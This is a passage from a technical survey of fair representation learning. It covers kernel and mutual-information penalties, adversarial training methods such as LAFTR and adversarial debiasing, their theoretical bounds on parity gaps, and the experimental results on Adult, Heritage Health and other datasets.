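A decoder that receives Z and S and assigns a probability p(x | z, s) to each record has an average loss of −E[log p(x | z, s)]. No decoder can have a loss below the true uncertainty H(X | Z, S), so replacing the entropy with the loss can only increase the right-hand side:

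I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X | S) − E[log p(x | z, s)]

Finally, I(Z;X) is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution for one person, q(z | x), and its distribution over everyone, q(z):

I(Z;S) ≤ E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z))] − H(X | S) − E[log p(x | z, s)]

The encoder can lower this bound by discarding information in X that the decoder doesn't need, especially information about S, which the decoder receives separately. The owner needs S only during training, whereas the Variational Fair Autoencoder also uses it to encode each new person.

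The term H(X | S) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. But it is usually unknown, so the owner cannot compute the bound on I(Z;S) from the training loss. The bound is also loose if the decoder reconstructs poorly.

On Adult, the new method matched the Variational Fair Autoencoder's 84.2% accuracy in predicting income and lowered the attacker's accuracy in predicting gender from 88.2% to 77.6%. By the same calculation as before, the worst-case parity gap is still at least 31 percentage points. On German credit, the methods performed about equally.

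### From information to parity

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that a bound on I(Z;S) also limits the parity gap of every classifier on Z. The proof, slightly simplified, has three steps. Let π be the share of people in group 1, P₀ and P₁ the distributions of Z in groups 0 and 1, and P the overall distribution of Z.

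1. Mutual information is a weighted average of divergences: I(Z;S) = (1 − π) · KL(P₀ ‖ P) + π · KL(P₁ ‖ P).
2. Because P mixes the two groups, TV(P₀, P) = π · TV(P₀, P₁) and TV(P₁, P) = (1 − π) · TV(P₀, P₁).
3. With natural logarithms, a divergence is at least 2 · TV², a result called Pinsker's inequality.

Together, these steps give I(Z;S) ≥ 2π(1 − π) · TV(P₀, P₁)². Since the parity gap cannot exceed the total variation distance,

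gap ≤ √( I(Z;S) / (2π(1 − π)) )

Gupta and colleagues use a sharper inequality in the third step, but they bound the gap by twice the total variation distance, so their published limit is roughly twice as high for small gaps.

The earlier example with three codes had a total variation distance of 0.2. With groups of equal size, its mutual information is about 0.03, and the formula limits the gap to 0.24. If one group makes up only 10% of people, the same mutual information allows a gap of up to 0.41. A fixed limit on mutual information therefore gives weaker protection when one group is small.

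Gupta and colleagues' training method replaces the decoder in Moyer and colleagues' objective with a contrastive test, in which a scoring function has to match a person's record to the right z among several from the same group. The encoder then doesn't have to preserve enough detail to rebuild the whole record. The method also rewards information about Y that remains after S is known, because rewarding all information about Y would also reward the part that Y shares with S. Gupta and colleagues summarized the trade-off between accuracy and parity in a score with a maximum of 1. Their method scored 0.307 on Adult and 0.319 on Heritage Health, compared with 0.182 and 0.191 for Moyer and colleagues' method.

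Most of these experiments used twice the weight on the contrastive term because this worked better. With that weight, the penalty is no longer an upper bound on I(Z;S). The theorem still holds for the true value of I(Z;S), but the training loss does not show how large that value is.

### Other distances and continuous attributes

MMD belongs to a family called integral probability metrics. Each metric is the largest difference between the groups' averages for any function in a chosen set. If the set contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the total variation distance. A smaller set is easier to handle but protects against fewer users, because a value of ε limits the gap in average scores to ε only for scoring functions in the set.

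Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, showed that a very small set of functions can be enough. They used only the functions that logistic regression can produce and proved that the resulting distance is zero only when the groups' distributions are identical. When the distance is small but not zero, the limit on unfairness depends on how complex the user's model is.

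Attributes such as age pose a different problem, because a dataset may contain only one person of any exact age. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, compare the distribution of Z at each age with the overall distribution and average the distances. To estimate the distribution at age 40, they also use people of nearby ages, giving less weight to those further from 40. The average distance, plus a term for how poorly the chosen functions approximate the user's model, limits how much average scores vary with age.

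The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also handles continuous attributes. It is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of Z and S and the one they would have if independent. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) applies it only to people with a positive label, which targets equal opportunity. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a Gaussian kernel for Z and a linear kernel for group membership. For two groups, HSIC then equals 2π²(1 − π)² times the squared MMD, where π is the proportion of people in one group. The multiplier is 0.125 for groups of equal size and 0.016 if one group makes up 10%, so HSIC may be low only because one group is small.

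### KINDER

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, November 2026) uses kernels to edit the representation itself instead of adding a penalty. It first passes z through many random cosine functions, whose products approximate a Gaussian kernel. Louizos and colleagues had used 500 such functions to speed up the MMD calculation. KINDER then averages the resulting features within each group, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and projects everyone's features onto the space perpendicular to those directions. More elaborate versions also remove directions linked to differences in covariance and higher moments.

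In its simplest version, the projection gives the groups the same average features, so every linear score has the same average in both groups. This does not guarantee parity when a bank applies a threshold to the score, for the same reason as in the 2013 model. Mogharabin and colleagues prove that the representation is fully independent of group membership under stronger assumptions. One is that each group's representations come from the same hidden variable through a group-specific linear map and shift. Removing every direction in which the maps and shifts differ then leaves the same distribution in each group. Another is that the statistics KINDER equalizes fully determine the groups' distributions.

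The experiments measured specific classifiers rather than the worst case. On Bias in Bios, where a model predicts occupations from biographies, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.9%. The model recognized a larger share of an occupation's members in some groups than in others, and the largest such gap fell from 47.3 to 41.5 percentage points. In a regression task on hospital records, KINDER reduced one network's average error but raised the error for the worst-off combination of race, gender and age from 5.55 to 7.01.

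### Small estimates from finite data

These guarantees apply to the whole population, but training uses a sample. Louizos and colleagues trained on batches of 100 people. If two groups of 50 come from the same distribution and the kernel averages 0.5 between different people, the formula for MMD² above gives 0.02 on average instead of 0, because it includes each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. The result also varies randomly between batches, so a single batch can't distinguish a small real difference from none.

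A larger sample reduces the noise, but some differences between the groups can still have little effect on the kernel penalty. For example, an encoder could make the third decimal digit of z even for group 0 and odd for group 1. This would barely change the MMD computed with a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width, but an attacker who checked that digit would identify everyone's group. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) notes that the power of MMD tests depends strongly on the kernel and on how the data are represented, and can fall as the number of dimensions grows.

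The estimate is also biased in the owner's favor if it comes from the training data, because the encoder was trained to make it small. A fairer check uses people who were not in that data. When one group is much smaller, the owner should not discard members of the larger group to equalize the sizes, because *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) shows that using all available data makes the test better at detecting differences.

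## 2015 to 2018: training the encoder against an adversary

A kernel penalty compares the groups using a family of functions that the owner chooses before training. An adversary is a classifier that learns from the data how to tell the groups apart, and keeps learning as the representation changes. The 2013 team had tried using an adversary but abandoned it because they found it unstable. In 2015, other researchers revived the approach with a training method developed for a different problem.

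### Predictability minimization

Training one network against another's predictions is older than research on fairness. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, wanted a network to describe its inputs with binary symbols that are statistically independent of each other. Each symbol is the output of one unit, and a separate predictor learns to guess it from the outputs of all the other units. The predictor is trained to lower its squared error, and the unit is trained to raise it. If even the best predictor does no better than a constant guess, the unit is independent of the rest. In fair representation learning, the quantity to predict is S, which is fixed, so only the representation can change to raise the error.

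Schmidhuber had already identified the main difficulties. The argument assumes that every predictor is always "as good as it can be", so in practice the predictors need retraining whenever the units change. Updating both at once is quicker but can be unstable, although it caused no major problems in Schmidhuber's small experiments. The predictors must also be powerful enough to detect how the units depend on each other. If one unit is on exactly when two others disagree, a linear predictor cannot detect the relationship, so training does not push the units to remove it.

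### Gradient reversal

The training method came from domain adaptation, where a model learns from one kind of data and must work on another. For example, a developer may need to classify book reviews but have labels only for movie reviews. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained an encoder together with a label predictor and a domain classifier, which predicts which domain an example comes from. They wanted features that predict the label but have the same distribution in both domains.

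Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. This procedure works backwards from the loss to find its gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, and then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The domain classifier should learn in this way, while the encoder should move in the direction that raises the domain classifier's loss. Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the two. On the way forward, it passes Z on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With L_Y for the label loss, L_S for the domain classifier's loss and μ for the learning rate, the updates are:

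encoder weights: θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ · ∂L_S/∂θ)

domain classifier weights: φ ← φ − μ · ∂L_S/∂φ

Standard software can therefore train all the parts in a single run.

Suppose the encoder computes z = w · x with w = 0.5, and the classifier gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−u·z)) that S = 1, with u = 1. For a person with x = 2 and S = 1, z is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The gradient of the classifier's loss is −0.27 for u and −0.54 for w. Ordinary training would raise both weights and make S easier to predict. With λ = 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient for w from −0.54 to +0.54, so u still rises but w falls. At a learning rate of 0.1, w drops to 0.446, and a classifier with the old value of u would give the correct group a probability of 0.71. This example omits the label loss, which would also affect w.

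Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, linked this training to the H-divergence, a distance between two distributions that depends on a chosen set H of classifiers:

d_H = 2 · max over h in H of |P₀(h = 1) − P₁(h = 1)|

If H contained every possible classifier, this would be twice the total variation distance, but with a smaller H it can be lower. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell the two distributions apart, measures its balanced error ε and computes 2 · (1 − 2ε). In the earlier example with three codes, the lowest balanced error is 0.4 and the formula also gives 0.4, which is twice the distance of 0.2.

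The theory requires that the domain classifier be able to represent every function that the label predictor can represent. In domain adaptation, a developer can arrange this because they design both. But a data owner who releases a representation doesn't know which models its users will train.

### Edwards and Storkey's four networks

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the method to fairness, with protected groups in place of domains. Their model has four networks:

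- The encoder turns X into Z.
- The decoder rebuilds X from Z, and C is its mean squared error.
- The predictor estimates Y from Z, and E is its cross-entropy loss.
- The adversary outputs a(Z), its estimate of the probability that S = 1.

The measure of leakage, D, is the average of S · log a(Z) + (1 − S) · log(1 − a(Z)). This is the adversary's cross-entropy loss with the sign changed, so it is never positive and comes closer to zero as the adversary's predictions improve. The joint loss is

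L = α · C + β · D + γ · E

Training adjusts the adversary to raise L and the other three networks to lower it. Without C and E, the encoder could minimize L by giving everyone the same Z. An owner with only one prediction task in mind can set α to zero, and one with no particular task in mind can set γ to zero.

In principle, the adversary should reach its best possible performance after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered this unrealistic, so they updated the adversary on one small batch of data and the other networks on the next. They offered no proof that this process converges.

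The main difficulty was keeping the adversary from becoming too strong or too weak to train the encoder. If a logistic adversary assigns probability p to the correct group, the gradient that reaches Z is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the encoder hardly changes, even though Z reveals almost everything about S. If the adversary is poor, the gradient may be large but contains little information about how Z encodes S. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes improved the results.

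They also proved that the parity gap of a classifier on Z is at most half the H-divergence between the groups, provided that H contains that classifier and the opposite of every classifier in H. This follows because the H-divergence is twice the largest gap that any classifier in H produces.

The proof covers only the people in the sample. Extending it to the wider population requires adding a margin, which Ganin and colleagues give as 4 · √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n) for the H-divergence. Here n is the number of people sampled from each group, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. Logistic regression on 99 numbers has a VC dimension of 100. With 10,000 people per group and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.92, which adds 0.46 to the limit on the parity gap. Margins of this kind tend to be much larger than necessary,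 but without a tighter one the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for new applicants.

### Comparison with the prototype model

Edwards and Storkey compared their model with the 2013 prototype model on two datasets, Adult and Diabetes. The Adult task was the same as in 2013. Diabetes has records of about 100,000 hospital patients. Its task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted, and S indicated whether the patient was white.

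They tried 100 random settings for each model and repeated the whole comparison on five random splits of the data. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial model scored higher at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes. Raising β relative to γ at first reduced the gap roughly in proportion, but further increases had little effect.

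The prototype model often got stuck during training and needed many attempts to do well, so the random search was probably a fairer test of it than a single run would have been. However, the scores are for the logistic regression trained with the encoder, so they don't show how unfair another user's classifier could be.

The decoder in this model must rebuild the whole record from Z, including the parts that depend on S, but the adversary's penalty removes S from Z. Wang and colleagues eased this conflict by giving S to the decoder separately, as in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, and adding an adversary on Z.

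### Which people the adversary sees

Training an adversary requires data on people whose S is known, and the choice of these people affects the kind of fairness that results. Beutel, Chen and colleagues studied this at Google in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017), using gradient reversal. They were concerned that companies often don't know their users' race or age, and that finding out can be expensive.

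If the adversary is trained on a representative sample of everyone, training pushes Z towards independence from S, and therefore towards demographic parity. If it is trained only on people with Y = 1, training pushes Z towards independence from S among those people, which corresponds to equal opportunity. Beutel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that detects dangerous content and should not be biased by topic. An adversary trained only on harmless posts penalizes the encoder for revealing their topic. The encoder can still use signs of danger specific to one topic, such as particular slurs.

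They tested this on Adult, where women make up a third of the people but only 15% of those earning more than $50,000. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 0.191. The share of people it classified correctly differed between men and women by 0.108 among low earners and by 0.059 among high earners. They then varied the adversary's data in three ways:

| What varied | Options | Finding |
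|---|---|---|
| Gender mix | Equal numbers, or the dataset's own mix | Equal numbers reduced all the gaps much more and gave steadier results, but lowered accuracy |
| Income | Low earners, high earners, or equal numbers of both | Each income group's data helped most with the gap in that group, and using both helped on every measure |
| Number of people | 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 | In most cases, even 500 had a significant effect |

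The 500 people were only 1.5% of the training data, which is encouraging for an owner who knows S for only a few people. But the experiment measured the model's own predictions, and a sample large enough to improve one classifier may be too small to train an adversary that finds everything a later attacker could.

Using equal numbers of both labels also differs slightly from aiming for demographic parity. Suppose Z equals Y, and the adversary's sample contains as many repayers as defaulters in each group. Z is then independent of S in the sample, so no adversary can do better than guessing. But in the population from the earlier loan example, with base rates of 80% and 60%, the same Z allows a parity gap of 0.2.

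### An adversary that measures the gap

Madras and colleagues kept Edwards and Storkey's four networks but changed what the adversary maximizes, so that its best possible score equals the largest gap any user could produce. They called the method Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations, or LAFTR. For demographic parity, an adversary h that guesses 0 or 1 has the value

V(h) = P₀(h = 0) + P₁(h = 1) − 1

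A guesser's value is the share of group 0 it identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, minus 1. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect identification gives 1. Each group counts equally, whatever its size. In the example with three codes, the best guesser has a value of 0.2.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y. The adversary's value is the sum of its four success rates, one for each combination of group and label, minus 2. For equal opportunity, only people with one of the two labels count.

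The theorem states that the value of the optimal adversary is at least as large as the parity gap of any binary classifier g on Z. Suppose g accepts group 0 more often, so that its gap is P₀(g = 1) − P₁(g = 1). Now take the adversary that guesses the opposite of g, with h = 1 − g. It guesses group 0 for everyone whom g accepts and group 1 for everyone whom g rejects. Its value is

V(1 − g) = P₀(g = 1) + P₁(g = 0) − 1 = P₀(g = 1) − P₁(g = 1)

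which is exactly the gap. If g accepts group 1 more often, the adversary h = g works in the same way. The optimal adversary does at least as well as this one, so its value is at least the gap.

For instance, a bank that approves 40% of men and 25% of women has a gap of 0.15. An adversary that guesses "man" for every approved applicant and "woman" for every rejected one correctly identifies 40% of the men and 75% of the women. Adding those two rates and subtracting 1 gives the same gap (0.40 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.15).

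The proof for equalized odds applies the same argument within each label. The adversary needs Y as an input because the group with the higher approval rate can differ between labels. If g approves more men among the defaulters but more women among the repayers, the adversary must predict "man" for an approved defaulter and "woman" for an approved repayer. This adversary's value is the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates.

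The adversary in these proofs receives only the predictions of g. Training against such an adversary can limit only g's unfairness, so LAFTR gives the adversary it trains against the representation Z.

### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Edwards and Storkey's adversary minimizes cross-entropy over the whole dataset, so a small group has little influence. Madras and colleagues show the effect with a Z that is either 0 or 1, distributed as follows:

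| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Even among people with Z = 1, only 40% belong to group 1, so the best adversary under cross-entropy assigns group 0 the higher probability for everyone, and its yes-or-no predictions have a value of 0. But an adversary that predicts group 1 whenever Z = 1 has a value of 0.92/0.95 + 0.02/0.05 − 1, or about 0.37. A user who accepts only people with Z = 0 would produce a parity gap of that size.

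Cross-entropy still reflects part of the leak, because the adversary's probabilities differ between the two codes. Knowing Z lowers the adversary's loss by 0.032. If the groups were equal in size, with the same two distributions of Z, it would lower the loss by 0.115. The penalty for the same potential gap is therefore less than a third as large when one group makes up 5% of people as when the groups are equal.

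Madras and colleagues acknowledge that LAFTR's objective can be difficult to optimize. To train the adversary with gradients, they let it output any number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability of guessing group 1. The theorem still holds for the average over these random guesses.

### Results on Adult and Heritage Health

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR more strictly than Edwards and Storkey had tested their model. After training the encoder, they froze it and trained a new classifier on Z, using data about other people and no fairness penalty. This simulates the indifferent user, who wants only accuracy.

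On Adult, with gender as S, they trained encoders with the objectives for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. When the gaps were small, each objective gave the most accurate classifiers at a given level of the gap it targets, and the parity objective also did better than cross-entropy. The advantage was uneven at larger gaps, which they attributed to unstable training.

The second experiment tested whether one representation could serve tasks it was not trained for. They used data on more than 60,000 patients from the Heritage Health insurance dataset, with S showing whether a patient was over 70. They trained the encoder so that the records could be reconstructed from the representation, while satisfying equalized odds for the Charlson Index, an estimate of the risk of death based on a patient's illnesses. They then trained new classifiers to predict whether patients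 had filed claims for each of ten groups of medical conditions.

The table gives the average equalized-odds gap over the ten tasks, calculated from the separate results. The gap is the sum of the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates, so it can be as high as 2. The last column shows how accurately a new neural network, trained as an attacker, predicted S. Always guessing the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

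| Input to the new classifiers | Average gap | Attacker accuracy on S |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.26 | Not reported |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.24 | 78.7% |
| Representation from a network with a penalty on unfair predictions | 0.23 | 78.4% |
| Representation trained against an adversary that sees only predictions and labels | 0.25 | About 79% |
| LAFTR representation | 0.16 | 76.1% |

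LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and was only slightly less accurate than the other representations. For one group of conditions, the gap fell from 0.419 with the original records to 0.199, but for another it was still 0.439. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20% over the original records, although the gaps it lists for the separate tasks imply about 40%.

Penalizing unfair predictions on the original task did little to make predictions on the new tasks fairer, which supports applying the adversary to the representation Z. But the theorem covers equalized odds only for the label used in training, the Charlson Index, so the smaller gaps on the ten new tasks are an experimental finding and not a guaranteed result.

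The attacker's accuracy of 76.1%, against 74% for guessing, implies a worst-case parity gap of at least 0.08, compared with at least 0.18 for the ordinary network's representation. LAFTR therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about age. Some should remain, because an encoder trained for equalized odds is allowed to reveal age to the extent that the Charlson Index does.

The experiment also confirms that a small kernel distance (MMD) between groups does not guarantee that an attacker can't recover group membership. One representation trained against an adversary applied to its predictions had an MMD of 0.000034, slightly above LAFTR's 0.000027 and far below the ordinary network's 0.011. The attacker was still 78.7% accurate on it, the same as on the ordinary network's representation.

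### The missing optimal adversary

The theorem limits every classifier's gap by the value of the optimal adversary. Training supplies one particular adversary, whose value can only be lower. If h is the trained adversary and h* the optimal one,

V(h) ≤ V(h*) = TV(P₀, P₁)

Like an attacker on a finished representation, the trained adversary therefore gives only a lower limit on the worst gap. Even if that limit is 0.02, a stronger model may still identify everyone's group. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this by saying that their bounds hold "in the limit of adversarial training". They also warn that an owner with a weak adversary will underestimate the unfairness a hostile user can cause.

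The same problem appears when one measures leakage as mutual information. Wang and colleagues use the inequality

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − (the adversary's cross-entropy loss)

which becomes an equality only for the optimal adversary. With two equal groups, H(S) is about 0.693. An adversary with a loss of 0.693 has learned nothing, and the inequality says only that the mutual information is at least zero. Moyer and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, is an upper bound, although it includes a term that is usually unknown.

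An adversary can miss group membership because its design cannot represent the pattern that reveals S. In the earlier data on income and savings, only a comparison of the two columns reveals the group, a pattern that Schmidhuber's linear predictors could not detect. If the four combinations of high and low are equally common, the best logistic regression under cross-entropy gives every person a probability of 0.5. All its weights are zero, so no gradient reaches the encoder, and an encoder that releases both columns unchanged is not penalized. A network with one hidden layer can learn to compare the columns and identify everyone's group.

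An adversary can also predict group membership less accurately than its architecture allows, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Ganin and Lempitsky noted that a domain classifier's loss measures the difference between distributions only if the classifier is trained optimally. In LAFTR, the adversary had a single hidden layer, with 8 units for Adult and 20 for Heritage Health, and took one training step for each step of the encoder. A bank could easily train a larger network on the finished representation for much longer. Attacks on trained encoders from 2018 onwards showed that an adversary can miss group information during training that a later classifier recovers.

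### Attempts to make training more stable

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, argued that making S unpredictable to every adversary is too hard an optimization problem in practice. They replaced the adversary with a critic that estimates the Earthmover distance between the groups' representations. The critic's output may change by at most K for each unit of distance in Z. The Earthmover distance equals the largest difference between the groups' average outputs that any such critic can produce, divided by K.

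The resulting guarantee covers only users whose scores also change gradually with Z. If everyone in group 0 has z = 0 and everyone in group 1 has z = 0.01, the distance between the groups is 0.01, and a score that changes by at most 1 per unit of z has almost the same average in both. But a bank that accepts everyone above 0.005 rejects all of group 0 and accepts all of group 1.

Feng and colleagues also used a linear critic. Like a linear kernel, it can detect only a difference between the groups' means. Their method may be easier to train, but a linear critic cannot show that the distance is small.

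Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, kept the adversary and adjusted how much each network learns from a batch. The aim was to solve the problem that Edwards and Storkey had met with adversaries that were too strong or too weak. Knobbout measures the adversary's skill on each batch by

δ = max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

where g is the share of the larger group in the batch. If 60% of a batch belongs to one group and the adversary is 80% accurate, δ is 0.5. When δ is near 0, the encoder largely ignores the adversary and trains as an ordinary autoencoder, which gives the adversary time to improve. When δ is near 1, the adversary almost stops learning and the encoder responds to it. Knobbout calls this dampening. It replaces Edwards and Storkey's fixed thresholds with a gradual adjustment.

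Stacking, which Knobbout took from earlier work, trains encoders in sequence. Once an encoder has removed some information about S, the owner freezes it and trains a new encoder on its output. Later encoders cannot restore what an earlier one has removed, but each may also discard useful information. The owner can continue until an adversary's accuracy falls below a chosen limit, such as 60%. Such a limit is easier to explain than a weight in a loss function.

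In one test, 512 numbers represented each of 25,000 movie reviews, and S was whether the review was positive. After training the encoders, Knobbout trained new attackers on other reviews. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows the mean and spread over ten runs.

| Training method | Logistic regression attacker | Neural network attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 79% ± 1 | 81% ± 0 |
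| Edwards and Storkey's method, neural network adversary | 68% ± 12 | 69% ± 12 |
| Edwards and Storkey's method, logistic regression adversary | 62% ± 14 | 65% ± 13 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 58% ± 3 | 61% ± 4 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 53% ± 3 | 53% ± 3 |

With Edwards and Storkey's method, the weaker adversary, logistic regression, gave better protection on average. Knobbout's explanation is that it learns faster and so gives the encoder more useful gradients after each step. An owner cannot rely on a larger adversary alone, because the training must also give that adversary enough time to learn.

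The improvement was smaller on images of handwritten digits, where S was whether the digit was an 8 and always guessing that it wasn't would be 90% accurate. A neural network attacker was 93% accurate against three stacked encoders and 95% accurate against Edwards and Storkey's method. Against a single encoder with dampening, it was 98% accurate, close to the 99% it reached without any adversary in training.

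Knobbout warns that a strong attacker may still recover what a weak adversary missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

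## 2018: adversarial debiasing of a classifier's predictions

LAFTR and its predecessors train the adversary on the representation Z. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains it only on the classifier's prediction Ŷ. The paper's name for this method, adversarial debiasing, became the usual one. The method aims to make one classifier fair instead of every classifier trained on Z, so the adversary has a much easier problem.

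### What the adversary receives

The model has two parts. The predictor, with weights W, turns X into Ŷ, and the adversary tries to work out S. Its data depend on the kind of fairness the developer wants:

- For demographic parity, the adversary receives Ŷ alone.
- For equalized odds, it also receives the true label Y, as in LAFTR, so Ŷ helps it only by revealing something about S that Y does not.
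- For equal opportunity, it receives Ŷ and trains only on people with the relevant label.

Ŷ here means the score before rounding to yes or no, because rounding would stop the gradient from reaching the predictor.

An optimal adversary's cross-entropy loss is H(S | Ŷ), the uncertainty about S that remains once Ŷ is known. If this equals H(S), the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Similarly, the predictor satisfies equalized odds if H(S | Ŷ, Y) equals H(S | Y).

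LAFTR's theorem also needs an optimal adversary, but a near-optimal one is much easier to find when its input is Ŷ, a single number in a yes-or-no task, than when it is a representation with many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple adversary is enough when Y and S are discrete, however complex the predictor. They also prove that if training converges, the adversary gains nothing from Ŷ. The proof assumes convex loss functions, and they acknowledge that this is mostly untrue of neural networks.

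### The projection rule

Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss L_P with respect to the predictor's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A with respect to the same weights. With learning rate η, the update is

W ← W − η · (g − proj_h(g) − α · h), where proj_h(g) = (g·h / h·h) · h

The projection proj_h(g) is the part of g that points along h. Without this term, the rule is ordinary gradient reversal, with α in place of λ.

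Take a predictor with two weights, where g = (2, 2), h = (1, 0), α = 0.5 and η = 0.1. For a small step, each loss changes by roughly its gradient times the step:

| Rule | Step | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| g alone | (−0.20, −0.20) | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| g − αh (gradient reversal) | (−0.15, −0.20) | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| g − proj_h(g) | (0, −0.20) | −0.40 | 0 |
| Full rule | (0.05, −0.20) | −0.30 | +0.05 |

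Under gradient reversal, the adversary's loss L_A falls, so the step makes S easier to predict. Lowering the first weight improves the prediction by more than the penalty can offset. An α above 2 would also prevent the fall in L_A, but this threshold, (g·h) / (h·h), changes at every step. With the projection, any positive α raises L_A. The last term is still necessary, because with the projection alone, noise in the predictor's gradients would probably end up lowering L_A.

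The projection removes part of the predictor's update even when that part would serve both goals. If g in the example were (−2, 2), better predictions would also make S harder to predict. Gradient reversal would then lower L_P by 0.90 and raise L_A by 0.25, while the full rule would lower L_P by only 0.50 and raise L_A by only 0.05. The guarantee is also approximate in practice, because Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately and can therefore change the step's overall direction.

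The projection nevertheless performs better in experiments. In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (2019), Celis and Keswani compared the two rules on Adult and on synthetic data, using an adversary they designed. The projection always brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together. In *A Tale of Fairness Revisited* (2021), it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 88.1% without making the model less fair.

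### Error rates on Adult

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with sex as S, equalized odds as the aim and a logistic regression as the predictor. On 16,281 people not used in training, the error rates were:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

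Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and neither of the remaining differences between the sexes was statistically significant.

The model reached equality by predicting a high income for 195 more women than before, 193 of them low earners, and by missing 222 more of the high-earning men. The number of high-earning women it correctly identified rose only from 325 to 327. The parity gap, which the method did not target, fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

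Even this small model needed careful tuning. At first, training often settled on models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by increasing α in proportion to the square root of the step count and decreasing the learning rate in inverse proportion to the step count.

### Word analogies

Their other experiment used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from text. The task was to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to what?" The standard method computes v = woman + he − man and picks a word close to v. Zhang and colleagues' predictor learned a direction w and removed it from v, so its output was v − w(w·v). The protected attribute was the correct answer's position along a gender direction g, which they calculated from ten pairs of male and female words.

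Without an adversary, w was nearly perpendicular to g (w·g = 0.08), but with one, w·g rose to 0.55. The adversary also changed the closest answers to "he is to she as doctor is to what?" from nurse, nanny, fiancée and maid to nurse, obstetrician, pediatrician and dentist. Nurse stayed first because it is the nearest neighbor of doctor in these embeddings.

The method removed only part of the gender component. If g has length 1, a vector pointing along g keeps 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of that component. The evidence also consists of examples rather than a measurement over many analogies. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) described it as an open question how far the method can reduce bias.

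### Fair predictions from a network that knows the group

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows why fair predictions do not imply a fair representation. The predictor receives group membership S, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u, which is on average 1 higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression produced a score of about 0.7u + 0.7S. When trained for demographic parity, it produced 0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6 instead, using S to cancel the group difference in u. Since u − S has the same distribution in both groups, the new score is independent of S.

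A network could compute u and S in a hidden layer and combine them in the same way at the output. An adversary on Ŷ would have nothing to penalize, but a bank that trained a new classifier on the hidden layer could recover everyone's group and produce a parity gap of 1. The protection therefore extends only to users who receive Ŷ alone.

The results for LAFTR already suggested this, since an encoder trained against an adversary on its predictions revealed patients' age group about as well as an ordinary network did. But a data owner can no longer tell from the name "adversarial debiasing" which protection a tool offers. For instance, Critical Data's *Adversarial Debiasing (M04) API* cites Zhang and colleagues, but its adversary receives a hidden representation instead of the classifier's predictions.

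Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022) showed that real networks can also reach parity by encoding the group. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They chose nine attributes and formed all 72 ordered pairs, with one attribute as the prediction target and the other as the protected attribute. For each pair, they trained networks with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores, using twelve penalty strengths. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from the network's last hidden layer.

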